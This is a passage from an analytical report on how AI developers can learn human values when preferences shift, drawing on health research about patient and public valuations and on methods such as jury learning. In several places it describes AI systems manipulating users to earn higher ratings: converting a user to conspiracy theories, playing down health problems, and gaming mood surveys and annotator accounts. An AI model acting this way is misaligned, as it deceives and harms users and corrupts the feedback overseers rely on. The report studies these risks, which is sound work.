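| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays from the third round |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converting Bob pays at once |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system holds people to old wishes, or pushes them into lives they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he or she would have become without the system | It can push people in the same way, and it gives up on helping them to better preferences |
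| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | The designers have to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

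A system that asks people for their preferences at the start gains nothing by winning them over to new ones later, but it can still manipulate them into keeping the old ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him one and draw him back if he begins to have doubts.

The same objective can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He would never get round to it alone, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it despite his protests. So would an assistant that followed what he would have wanted without its influence, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

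The cautious objectives avoid this by forbidding too much. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, lets a system act only if no version of the person would rather it had done nothing. The system then looks for the best permitted policy. This correctly rules out showing Bob the theories. But an assistant bound by the rule could say little to a woman deciding whether to have a child, because one of her possible future selves would probably have preferred that it say nothing. It is also unclear what doing nothing means when someone has just asked a chatbot for advice.

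These are toy examples, and a rule that fails in one of them may still work well for most chatbot requests. There are also other possible objectives besides these eight, such as Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves. But if we count only the first and last Bob, that average too favours converting him once the last Bob has more than 55% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of how to do it.

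Their most important result concerns information that the scores leave out. They give the same scores as Bob's to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is energetic and glad she did, and wants the trainer to do the same next time. Most of us would probably approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, yet the two cases are mathematically identical. A value learner that had only the ratings couldn't tell the cases apart, however many ratings it had and whenever people gave them.

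### Telling a changed mind from noise

Suppose Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, now asks it for a burger. She may have changed her mind about eating healthily, or she may just be hungry. A developer who wants to respect real changes in preference has to distinguish them from temporary ones.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review how easily people's answers change without any lasting change in what they value. Hunger makes people more impatient. People plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. They favor a medical treatment more when told the share of patients who survive it than when told the equivalent share who die.

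Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and general values. Alice's craving belongs to the first layer and her wish to look after herself belongs to a deeper one. She can have both at once, so asking for a burger needn't mean she has changed her mind. She is much more likely to have changed it if she also asks for a burger after lunch, for a meal next week, when the question is worded differently.

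Carroll and colleagues agree that hunger and new information shouldn't normally count as changed preferences. But they point out that current methods of learning from feedback don't distinguish them from changed preferences. If an annotator prefers one answer on Monday and the other on Friday, her comparisons don't show whether she learned something, was tired or now cares about different things.

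Repeatedly asking people to choose can change what they want, because people often come to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Someone who is undecided about emigrating may therefore form an opinion partly because a developer kept asking for one, and the developer would then mistake that opinion for a stable preference.

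### Lasting changes that people shouldn't trust

Even if Bob's new opinions are stable, they may be a bad guide. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system's influence on people's values is acceptable if the values stay coherent, the person endorses them on reflection, they rest on sound beliefs, the system stays within limits that prevent manipulation, and the person ends up more able to act. They don't ask systems to avoid influence altogether, which would be impossible because almost any advice has some influence. They also point out that schools try to teach fairness and health campaigns try to discourage smoking, and few of us object.

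The requirement of sound beliefs distinguishes Bob from Diana most clearly. Both approve of what happened to them, so their endorsement distinguishes them only if they reflect carefully enough to expose Bob's errors. But Bob's approval depends on false theories, while Diana's depends on how she feels after exercise, which she is right about. As a possible remedy, Carroll and colleagues mention scoring an outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That would remove the reward for converting Bob, much as revealing the television's resolution removed the reward for false promises. It would also address the cases in Sharma and colleagues' study where users were grateful for their conspiracy theories, provided someone could establish that the theories were false.

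Whether someone was manipulated depends on how the change came about, which a rating doesn't record. A developer could keep the conversations as well as the ratings and, before asking for a verdict, tell people how the system had influenced them. Diana would probably still be glad to learn that the trainer had picked the moment she was most likely to give in. Alice might be much less pleased to learn that her assistant had played down her health problems because that made her give it higher ratings.

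These tests work less well when people disagree about which beliefs are sound. A man who joins a religious community on a chatbot's advice may be grateful ten years later because of beliefs he didn't hold before. Members think he has learned something and outsiders think he has been misled, so a developer can't correct his beliefs without taking a side. The tests also can't settle whether the values of a man who has adapted to an illness should guide advice to other people, since he has his facts right and no one has manipulated him.

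Developers can avoid part of the problem by training on reports from people the system couldn't have influenced, such as patients who had the operation before the chatbot existed. This removes the reward for talking users into being satisfied. It doesn't remove the reward for steering them towards outcomes that people come to accept regardless of what they have lost, because the earlier patients may also have adapted to their losses.

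## Which corrections from health research carry over to AI?

People who have lived an outcome may have adapted to what they lost, and people who haven't may misjudge what the outcome is like. Health researchers have long known about both problems and have tried several corrections. Each correction assumes a particular source of error, so it will help an AI developer only if that assumption also holds in training.

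### Asking people to picture the rest of their lives

Getting people to think about more areas of life did not reliably raise their ratings of life with a disability. *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions* (Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2001) asked members of the public how paraplegia, an amputation below the knee or partial blindness would affect a broad range of areas of life. This might have corrected their ratings if outsiders rate paraplegia too low because they think only about the wheelchair. In three experiments with ten versions of the questionnaire, ratings rose significantly only once, and the rise was small. An exercise with no effect would have a fair chance of producing one such result in ten tries.

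The exercise is based on the idea that outsiders misjudge life with paraplegia because of what they focus on, and that listing other parts of life will shift their focus. It may have failed because thinking about work, friendships and hobbies also reminds people of more things paraplegia could spoil.

To use this exercise in RLHF, an annotator comparing two answers about emigrating at sixty would first write down what would stay the same in the person's life. She is worse placed to do this than the people in the health surveys, because they could think about their own friends and jobs, while she knows the person only from a few lines of text. The exercise barely worked in health, so there is little reason to expect it to work here, though this is an inference and not a result from studies of annotators.

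### Asking people how they got over past troubles

Another exercise addresses people's tendency to overlook how they would adapt to an illness. Before people judge the illness, an interviewer asks them to remember something that upset them badly and how their feelings about it changed over time. Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) tried this in *Disability and Sunshine*, and people's ratings of life with paraplegia rose, according to a summary by McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010) in *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*.

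Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, gave a similar exercise to half of 359 people in an online survey. They used the *person trade-off*, which asks how many people in one group a programme would have to save to do as much good as saving a given number in another. Someone who thinks saving 125 people with paraplegia does as much good as saving 100 healthy people values life with paraplegia at 100/125, or 0.80. The exercise raised the value people placed on saving patients with paraplegia. It also narrowed the gap between their values for patients who already had paraplegia and patients who were about to get it to within 2%. That fits the idea that outsiders judge the first weeks of a condition instead of the years that follow.

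But in a larger study, the exercise had no effect on how people valued health conditions. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008), in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, asked 1,117 Americans to value four chronic conditions, including a colostomy and severe pain. This time they used the time trade-off and the standard gamble, in which people say what risk of death they would accept for a chance of a cure. The researchers speculate that the exercise changes how people expect a condition to feel without changing what they would give up to avoid it.

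If they are right, the exercise would do little for RLHF, because an annotator also makes a choice. She could come to believe that the man asking about his operation would be in good spirits without it, and still prefer the answer that recommends surgery. But the person trade-off is also a choice, and the exercise changed people's answers to it. It is also closer to an annotator's task in that both concern other people's lives. The evidence doesn't settle which result would hold for annotators, but the study that found no effect was three times as large and covered more conditions.

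A reminder that people adapt also has a problem that better evidence wouldn't remove. It pushes every judgment in the same direction, including judgments about chronic pain, which people find hard to get used to. Language models may make the same mistake, since a sentence about life satisfaction in one region also shifted Claude's predictions for other regions. A developer who knows which conditions people adapt to would do better to tell annotators directly.

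### Letting people hear from patients first

McTaggart Cowan and colleagues interviewed 200 people at home in two South Yorkshire towns about three health states, without saying at first that these were mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis. In the severe state, a person has extreme pain and can't climb five steps. Half the participants began by saying how much of a 25-year life they would give up to avoid each state.

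They then listened to three recordings of people with arthritis and discussed each with the interviewer. One woman had hidden her illness from her family until she needed five minutes to get out of a chair. Another had taken up swimming and now swam a mile at a time. The third had found that getting angry only made the pain worse. Afterwards, the participants valued the same states again.

| State | Public, before the recordings | Public, after the recordings | Patients, from an earlier study |
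|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The recordings closed two-thirds of the gap between the public's and patients' values for the moderate state, and about 40% of it for the severe state. For the mild state there was no gap, and the recordings pushed the public's value above the patients'. Some of the effect may therefore come from people seeing arthritis more favorably in general, rather than picturing each state more accurately.

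The other 100 participants heard the recordings before valuing anything. Their first values were 0.87, 0.66 and 0.36. These were 0.06, 0.02 and 0.11 higher than the first group's values before the recordings, but with about 90 usable answers in each group, differences of that size could be due to chance. This comparison deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because nobody in it had an earlier answer to revise. People who value a state, listen to patients and then value it again can easily guess what the interviewer hopes for.

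McTaggart Cowan and colleagues worried about that too. They found no significant difference between the two groups' values after the recordings, which they took as reassuring but not as proof. The result is only mildly reassuring, because both groups had heard the recordings with an interviewer present. The second group then saw patients' actual values, which significantly changed only its value for the severe state, from 0.36 to 0.42.

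Other attempts to inform the public had similar results. Brazier and colleagues describe one study that used multimedia to show the public patients with Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder, and another that used photographs of dental patients. In both, the informed public's values did not differ significantly from patients' values. Discussion without new information seems to have less effect. When a panel of 15 people valued 41 health states five times over six months, a group discussion made no significant difference to their valuations. Brazier and colleagues also caution that although it is easy to show that people's values have moved towards patients' values, it is hard to show that the people are better informed.

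The corresponding step in RLHF is to show annotators first-hand accounts of an outcome before they compare answers about it. The extra work is manageable. Spending 15 minutes on the accounts for each of 10,000 comparisons would add 2,500 hours, or less if annotators could reuse what they had learned for several comparisons about the same outcome.

Choosing the accounts is harder, because the procedure assumes that they are typical and that they describe the outcome the annotator is judging. The arthritis recordings came from a website for supporting patients, so they may have been too cheerful, and the speakers' arthritis did not match the three states in severity. McTaggart Cowan and colleagues ask whether the public should hear only from patients who have fully adapted or from a wider range, including some who cope in ways that few would admire. A developer would have to answer that question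 for emigration, parenthood and every other outcome people ask about. The same accounts would also sway some annotators more than others, since younger and healthier people raised their values more than others did. Even so, using accounts is the most promising correction for outsiders, because it gives them information about the particular outcome.

### Recording feelings as they happen

Corrections for insiders address different suspected errors, including faulty memory. When people sum up a period of their lives, they tend to give too much weight to its best or worst moments and its end, and too little to how long each feeling lasted. Researchers can avoid relying on these summaries by asking people how they feel at random moments.

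When Riis and colleagues did this with dialysis patients and healthy people, the correction raised the healthy people's average but made no difference to the patients', because the patients' memory of the week matched their recorded mood. Patients answered 72% of the prompts and healthy people 78%, and people who missed more prompts were no happier or sadder on average, so selective answering probably doesn't explain the result. They also cite a study in which Americans and Asians recorded similar moods but the Americans remembered theirs as better. Memory errors evidently differ between groups, so a developer can't correct for them by adjusting everyone's recollections by the same amount.

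After a chatbot has advised a man about his operation, his phone could ask him at random times over the next year how he feels. This would avoid relying on his memory, and the assumption that memory distorts holds at least as well for chatbot users as for patients. But his mood also depends on his job, his marriage and the weather, so it doesn't by itself show whether the advice was good. Riis and colleagues needed 49 matched pairs of people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 on their five-point scale. To detect half that difference, they would have needed about 200 pairs.

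Sampled moods are therefore nearly useless for scoring one answer, but they could be very good for comparing people who had an operation with similar people who declined it. A developer could use such records to train the world model in hindsight simulation, so that a simulated year on dialysis reflects patients' moods rather than healthy people's fears. This is also an inference, and the records would cover only mood.

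### Giving a scale fixed points

Sampling doesn't help if "very pleasant" has come to mean something else. Even plain words can shift in meaning. Brazier and colleagues quote a patient with a spinal cord injury who, answering a questionnaire item about walking, "just kind of took it as wheeling". Lacey and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated that the women they were shown earned fewer dollars than the men but described the women as more financially successful, apparently because they judged women by a lower standard. A dollar is worth the same whoever earns it, which is a reason to ask about things people can count, such as how many days they left the house last week.

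Where there is nothing to count, researchers can define the ends of the scale and add fixed cases in between. Lacey and colleagues defined 0 as a life no better than death and 100 as an ideal quality of life. Through repeated pilot tests, they found 23 conditions whose ratings were spread fairly evenly along the scale. These are some of the averages:

| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Needing glasses to drive | 83.3 |
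| A long, unpleasant commute | 64.7 |
| Working for a boss you hate | 53.6 |
| A bad marriage or relationship | 42.8 |
| Paralysis from the neck down | 15.5 |

Suppose an emigrant rates her first year abroad at 70. If she also says it was worse than a year of working for a boss she hated, her 70 is probably too high. A change in how she uses the scale would alter her rating, but it shouldn't alter which year she considers worse.

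The method assumes that the fixed cases mean the same thing to everyone. But in the study that developed them, people with diabetes ranked diabetes higher than other people did, so a case is a poor marker for anyone who has experienced it. Using several cases mostly solves this problem, because few people have experienced many of them.

Pairwise comparison in RLHF already avoids the problem within one sitting, but it can return when a developer compares a user's feedback from different years. Fixed cases should carry over well to this hindsight feedback, because they cost almost nothing and don't depend on anything peculiar to illness. No AI experiment in the research covered here has tested them.

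### Asking the same people again

Following people over time measures how each person changes instead of how groups differ, but it assumes that each person's standards stay the same between reports. In two studies, Peeters, Smith and colleagues followed people with new disabilities, who expected their wellbeing to improve significantly but later reported little improvement. This suggests that newly disabled people overestimate how well they will adapt. Healthy people, by contrast, underestimate how well they would adapt to a disability.

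But *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* raises a doubt. The patients reported no improvement at all, which is odd because they were recovering from surgery. Suppose a man rates his life at 50 and expects to reach 70. A year later he has reached what he used to call 70, but he has grown used to doing better and now calls it 50. His prediction was right, but the two ratings make it look wrong. Repeated reports therefore also need fixed reference cases.

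Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment provides evidence from AI. Ratings of one chatbot fell once people learned whether its advice was true, so asking twice exposed an error that asking once would have missed. But only minutes passed between the ratings, so nobody's standards had time to change. Over a year, their standards might change, and the chatbot could be the cause. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob would give glowing reports at every follow-up once he believed the conspiracy theories. A developer who follows users for that long needs to record what the system told them as well as their ratings.

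### Discounting unwelcome adaptation

Some people would go further and lower an insider's rating to remove the effect of denial, lowered expectations and the other less welcome kinds of adaptation described in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*.

Suppose a man's rating of his life rises from 40 to 70 in the ten years after an accident, and an interviewer could establish that 12 points of the rise come from new skills, 8 from new goals and 10 from lowered expectations. If the developer subtracts only the points from lowered expectations, the rating is 60. If the developer also subtracts the points from new goals, because the man had to give up sport, which he used to care about, it falls to 52.

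The choice between 60 and 52 depends on whether giving up an old goal counts as growth or as loss. Thoughtful people disagree about that, and no measurement can settle it. There is also no accepted way to work out the 12, the 8 and the 10. Eyal's ratio, which lowers current patients' ratings in line with those of former patients, isn't designed to separate kinds of adaptation.

A developer would face the same difficulty with far less scrutiny than a health agency gets. Anyone allowed to dismiss a user's contentment as lowered expectations can overrule whatever the user says. Developers can safely borrow the part of the correction that deals with false beliefs. If a rating depends on one, such as that no treatment exists, the developer can tell the person the truth and ask again, which removes the error without anyone having to guess its size. The rest shouldn't carry over, though this conclusion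 rests on an argument about who should get to decide, not on experimental results.

### Publishing both answers

Versteegh and Brouwer (2016), in *Patient and general public preferences for health states*, regard patients and the public as equally valid sources of values. They suggest that guidelines could require each analysis to report results under both. Suppose a health service pays up to £25,000 per QALY. Of the two £100,000 treatments compared earlier, it would fund the ten extra years of life under either set of values. It would fund the ten-year cure under public values, at £20,000 per QALY, but not under patient values, at about £33,000. Reporting both results would show that the decision on the cure depends on whose values are used.

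Brazier and colleagues object that somebody still has to decide. The health service might need two price limits instead of one. If it followed patients in one case and the public in the next, it would have trouble defending its decisions in court. They would rather agree on a single set of values.

The equivalent step in AI is to predict insiders' and outsiders' judgments separately. Models can do this to some extent. Giorgi and colleagues' model, trained on judgments of remarks about drugs, predicted different verdicts for juries with different shares of drug users. But training a chatbot still requires a single score for each answer, so Brazier and colleagues' objection applies there, as it does when an AI system helps allocate public money.

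It is much weaker when a chatbot gives personal advice. The chatbot can tell the man considering surgery how people with his condition rate it and how people without the condition imagine it, then let him decide. His decision needn't be consistent with anybody else's. The proposal may therefore suit advice better than the health budgets it was meant for. We don't know whether people would use both pieces of information well. Most of the women in Gilbert's speed-dating study wrongly thought a description would serve them better than a stranger's report.

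### Training changes what people are rating

The most important limit on borrowing from health research is that training changes a chatbot in whatever direction raises its ratings, whereas arthritis stays the same however highly patients rate it.

Respondents who want to please the interviewer add some error to a health survey, and researchers can look for it by comparing groups, as McTaggart Cowan and colleagues did. A chatbot trained on people's ratings can learn to exploit the same weakness. Liang and colleagues' small model earned almost the highest possible rating from simulated customers who would have been better off buying nothing.

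An AI system could learn to use these corrections to raise its own ratings, a problem health researchers never faced because an illness cannot learn to influence a survey. A chatbot might learn to tell an unhappy emigrant that everyone settles in eventually, which is a version of the adaptation exercise, and she might then rate its advice more highly without being any better off. If the chatbot also picked the accounts that annotators read, training would favour cheerful stories about whatever it had recommended. If it knew when her phone was about to ask about her mood, it could send her a kind message a minute earlier. Developers can prevent much of this by keeping the accounts, the timing and the reference cases out of the system's control.

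### Some outcomes have no insiders yet

Nobody has grown old with an AI companion they have had since childhood. For outcomes like this, a developer can't show annotators first-hand accounts, sample the moods of people living with the outcome, or report those people's values alongside the annotators' own. The only corrections left are the two exercises in which outsiders think harder about the outcome, and these have the weakest evidence behind them.

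Health economists also can't find people living in every state they need to value. Among 8,600 people in three surveys, Brazier and colleagues found only 586 of the 3,125 states that the EQ-5D-5L can describe. Researchers can estimate values for the missing states because every state combines the same five kinds of problem. Answers from someone who has severe pain but walks easily help to value a state that combines severe pain with using a wheelchair. Life with an AI companion has no agreed list of parts. A developer could ask people about loneliness, or about depending on someone who never disagrees, but would have to guess how to combine their answers.

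People who have lived an outcome eventually appear, but the earliest will mostly be those who wanted it enough to try it first. They are therefore a poor guide to how everyone else would find it.

### People can leave many of the outcomes they choose

Most research on adaptation concerns lasting conditions that nobody chose. People ask chatbots about jobs, cities and relationships, which they choose and can often leave. As Smith and colleagues found with colostomy patients, people who expect a condition to end may put off getting used to it. An annotator who has learned from arthritis patients that people adapt may therefore overestimate how well an emigrant will adapt if she has kept her old flat and could move back.

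Choice may have the opposite effect, because people tend to like an option more once they have picked it. Studies of dialysis or paraplegia can't tell us how these two effects balance for a move abroad. Developers can reuse the methods for measuring adaptation from health research, but not the amounts those studies found. They should also record whether people could still reverse their choice when they gave their reports.

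### Which corrections are worth borrowing

Only a few of these verdicts have any support from experiments on AI systems, and even those tested a neighbouring question.

| Correction | What it assumes | Does it carry over? | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think about what stays the same | Outsiders err because they attend only to the loss | No, it barely worked in health | Inference |
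| Recall getting over past troubles | People will apply that experience when they choose | Doubtful, and misleading where people don't adapt | Inference, plus an AI experiment in which a prompt about one region affected others |
| Hear insiders' accounts first | The accounts are typical and fit the outcome | Yes, if insiders exist and the system doesn't pick the accounts | Inference |
| Sample feelings through the day | Memory distorts, and mood matters | Yes for learning how outcomes feel, no for scoring single answers | Inference |
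| Add fixed cases and clear labels | The cases mean the same to everyone | Yes, with several cases | Inference |
| Follow the same people | Their standards stay put | Yes when facts come to light; over years, only with fixed cases and a record of the system's influence | AI experiment for facts, inference for longer periods |
| Discount unwelcome adaptation | Someone can say which adaptation is unwelcome | No, except by correcting false beliefs and asking again | Inference |
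| Report both sets of values | Somebody can weigh two answers | Yes for personal advice, no for the single score used in training | AI experiment for predicting groups separately, inference for how people use the results |

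## How much weight should each kind of report get?

Suppose patients value their condition at 0.70, and members of the public who have read a description of it value it at 0.50. A developer or health service that needs a single number could use either value or one in between. A simple model of the two groups' errors shows what the developer or health service would need to know to choose well.

Let *v* be the true value of the condition. Insiders may have adapted in ways that keep them from noticing a loss, so their report is too high by an adaptation error, *a*. Outsiders tend to imagine the condition as worse than it is, so their report is too low by a forecasting error, *f*.

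Insiders' report = *v* + *a*

Outsiders' report = *v* − *f*

Gap between the reports = *a* + *f*

The 0.20 gap doesn't show how much of the error belongs to each group. The true value is 0.70 if insiders are exactly right and 0.50 if outsiders are. It can also lie outside the range of the two reports. If insiders understate it by 0.10, as depressed patients might, and outsiders understate it by 0.30, the true value is 0.80.

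A bigger survey would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much of the gap comes from each group's error. Errors that both groups share also don't show up in the gap. If many people in both groups refuse on religious grounds to trade away years of life, both groups' values will be too high, and the gap may look ordinary.

### The same reports can lead to opposite advice

A developer can still combine the reports by assuming a size for each error and a level of uncertainty about that size. The usual method is to correct each report for its expected error and then weight it by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the uncertainty. The figures below are invented examples of two analysts who see the same reports but make different assumptions.

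| | Analyst who trusts patients more | Analyst who trusts the public more |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders overstate by | 0.05 (uncertainty 0.05) | 0.15 (uncertainty 0.10) |
| Outsiders understate by | 0.10 (uncertainty 0.10) | 0.05 (uncertainty 0.05) |
| Insiders' report after correction | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Outsiders' report after correction | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Weight on insiders | 80% | 20% |
| Combined value | 0.64 | 0.55 |

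The analyst who trusts patients gives the insiders' report a precision of 1/0.05², or 400, and the outsiders' report a precision of 1/0.10², or 100. Insiders therefore get 80% of the weight, and the combined value is 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.64.

The difference between 0.64 and 0.55 would change the advice to the man who asked a chatbot about an operation. He can have six healthy years with surgery or ten years in his present condition without it, and the two are equally good if his condition is worth 0.60. At 0.64, the ten years are worth 6.4 QALYs, so he should decline surgery, but at 0.55 they are worth 5.5, so he should have it.

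The reports are weak evidence about which analyst is right. The analyst who trusts patients expected a gap of 0.15 and the other expected 0.20, both with an uncertainty of about 0.11. The actual gap of 0.20 is only about 10% more likely under the second analyst's assumptions. Yet both are fairly confident in their combined value, with an uncertainty of about 0.045, because they started out confident about the errors in the reports.

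The model also assumes both groups report on the same true value. Any part of the gap that comes from a change in what patients care about isn't an error.

### Could enough data separate values from errors?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the same problem arises whenever an AI system infers what people want from what they do. They model a person as a *reward function*, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes. They then suppose an observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

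Even this observer can't work out what the person wants, because any reward function fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour anyway.

Three explanations all predict that a woman will spend her life in a religious community. She may want exactly that life and be perfectly good at getting it. She may want nothing and act from habit. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and choose the worst option every time.

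Most of us would reject the last two as absurd, and scientists often reject absurd explanations because simpler ones exist. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity gives us no reason to reject these two. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The absurd explanations add only a line or two to that program. A realistic explanation probably adds much more, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Reversing both her wants and her planner in a realistic explanation also leaves her behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length.

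The claim that realistic explanations are more complex has been argued for but not proved. The theorem also applies only to reasonable programming languages, since someone could design a strange one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Even with these limits, collecting reports instead of watching choices doesn't avoid the problem, because a rating or a time trade-off answer is also something a person does.

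Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a value learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. A learner can't get these from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and they must share many of them, since their judgments often agree. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect him to win. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows his cards, but only if we assume, for instance, that she wants the same thing in both games.

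Few people would dispute some of the assumptions a developer can make, such as that a patient is mistaken if they believe no treatment exists when one does. Assumptions about how far patients overlook their losses are much easier to dispute, and errors in them can do serious harm. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites evidence that a slightly wrong model of how people behave can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what they want.

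### What evidence could fix the assumptions?

*Supervised Reward Inference* recommends studying people on tasks where their aims are already known. We know drivers want to avoid obstacles, for example, so researchers can estimate a driver's skill from how often he hits them. They can then apply what they learn about people's mistakes to tasks where the aims are unknown.

**Checkable predictions** apply the same idea to outsiders. In *Are preferences over health states informed?*, Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017) asked 62 members of the public how ill health would affect people's activities, enjoyment, independence, relationships and sense of being a burden, then compared the answers with patients' experience. The public underestimated how much anxiety and depression reduce enjoyment and harm relationships, compared with physical problems. Forecasting error therefore differs between parts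 of the same condition, so a single correction for all outsiders would be wrong. The comparison assumes that patients' reports are correct, which is easier to defend for questions about independence than for questions about the overall value of a life.

**Panels**, which follow the same people over time, remove differences between people but don't separate forecasting error from adaptation error, so they help less than they seem to. Suppose a woman predicts that life with a disability would be worth 0.50 and later, living with it, values it at 0.70. The 0.20 difference is the sum of her forecasting error and any adaptation error. A panel is more informative if it also records something countable, such as how many days a week she leaves the house. If that number has risen from one to five, more of the 0.20 probably reflects a better life.

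Researchers also have to allow for people changing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour generally assumed that a person behaves the same way throughout. Someone in her first year with a disability is still learning to live with it, so such a method could wrongly infer from her early failures at something that she isn't interested in it.

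**Momentary reports** avoid errors of memory. In Riis and colleagues' study, dialysis patients remembered their moods accurately while healthy people predicted them badly, which supports trusting patients if the value in question is mood. A cheaper method is to have people go through the previous day episode by episode and report how they felt in each. Researchers can then calculate the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling was a bad one. Brazier and colleagues report that economists object to such measures because people don't have to give anything up when they answer, which makes it unclear what the answers mean and whether they can be compared between people.

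**Choices to leave or return** require people to give something up. A man who leaves a religious community, lives outside it for two years and then goes back has known both lives and has twice accepted the losses that come with moving. If most members are able to leave but stay, and many of those who leave return, their praise for the community is less likely to be resignation. But a choice can have more than one explanation. The man may have gone back because all his friends were inside, so a developer would need to know what he had lost by leaving.

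These sources all require assumptions, but they have different weaknesses, so a large adaptation error becomes less plausible if moods, countable activities and decisions to return all suggest that insiders are right about their lives.

The right weight will also differ between outcomes. Brazier and colleagues describe a Swedish survey of about 46,000 people in which only 0.1%, or roughly 46 people, reported the worst level of mobility. Surveys may also miss the people whom an illness has hurt most. Both problems get worse with severity, so a weight for reports from lived experience that suits mild pain may be too high for severe disability.

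### Choosing whose labels count

AI researchers have a working method for setting these weights openly. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, start from the fact that most software trained on people's labels copies the majority. Their method lets a developer choose a panel instead. It has four steps:

1. A program learns from each annotator's past ratings to predict how that person would rate something new. In effect, it contains a model of every annotator.
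2. The developer fills twelve seats by describing who should sit in them. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), the moderator of a forum for parents gives eight of the twelve seats to parents.
3. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description from the pool of annotators, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages, so a few unusual juries have little effect.

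Gordon and colleagues trained the program on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90 overall and by 1.12 for Black annotators. A version given people's groups but not who they were was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning how people differ from others in their group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) similarly found that training large language models on people's age, gender, race and education did little to improve predictions of their ratings, while training on their own ratings helped much more.

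Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design panels, and could analyse 16 of the panels. These had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data. On average, their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments, and these tended to be comments that annotators disagreed about more. Some of that difference may not come from who was on the panels, because the study compared them with a different, less accurate program rather than with the same program using a panel that matched the original data.

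The makeup of a panel determines how much weight each group gets. If insiders value a condition at 0.70 and outsiders at 0.50, a panel of eight insiders and four outsiders averages about 0.63, close to the result of the analyst who trusts patients. A panel of three insiders and nine outsiders averages 0.55, the other analyst's result. But no panel can average more than 0.70 or less than 0.50, so if both groups are wrong in the same direction, changing the mix of members won't correct the error.

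The program can also find the smallest change to a panel that would reverse its verdict. If adding one more insider would change the advice to the man considering surgery, the developer knows that the advice depends on a disputed choice of weights.

### What a chosen panel leaves undecided

The method shows the results of choosing a particular jury, but someone still has to justify that choice. Gordon and colleagues list open questions, including who should pick the jurors, which cases need a new jury and how much weight a verdict should get relative to a human moderator's opinion. They warn that a platform could use its jury to avoid blame for its own decisions, and that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They recommend publishing the jury's composition.

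The developer of an AI system keeps power over it even when the people it affects vote on its outputs. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats those people as voters and the system's possible outputs as candidates. It excludes the company that controls the system from the electorate because the company ultimately decides how the system turns votes into an output.

Filling seats by category may also fail to bring in experience. In the moderators' test, a seat could specify only gender, race and political affiliation. Even a more relevant category may not be enough. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, and recruited half of them for relevant experience, such as having migrated. That half said the posts were more relevant to them, but their ratings of harm did not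 differ significantly from the other half's.

The preparation annotators were given seemed to matter more. Sixty of the 104 first read about a local dispute, talked with a chatbot about how it related to their own lives, and received a written summary of what they had said. They then rated the posts as more harmful than the other 44 did (3.12 versus 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed less with one another. In a smaller sample of written explanations, 51% of theirs drew on their own experience, a group they belonged to or rhetoric they recognised, compared with 21% of the others'.

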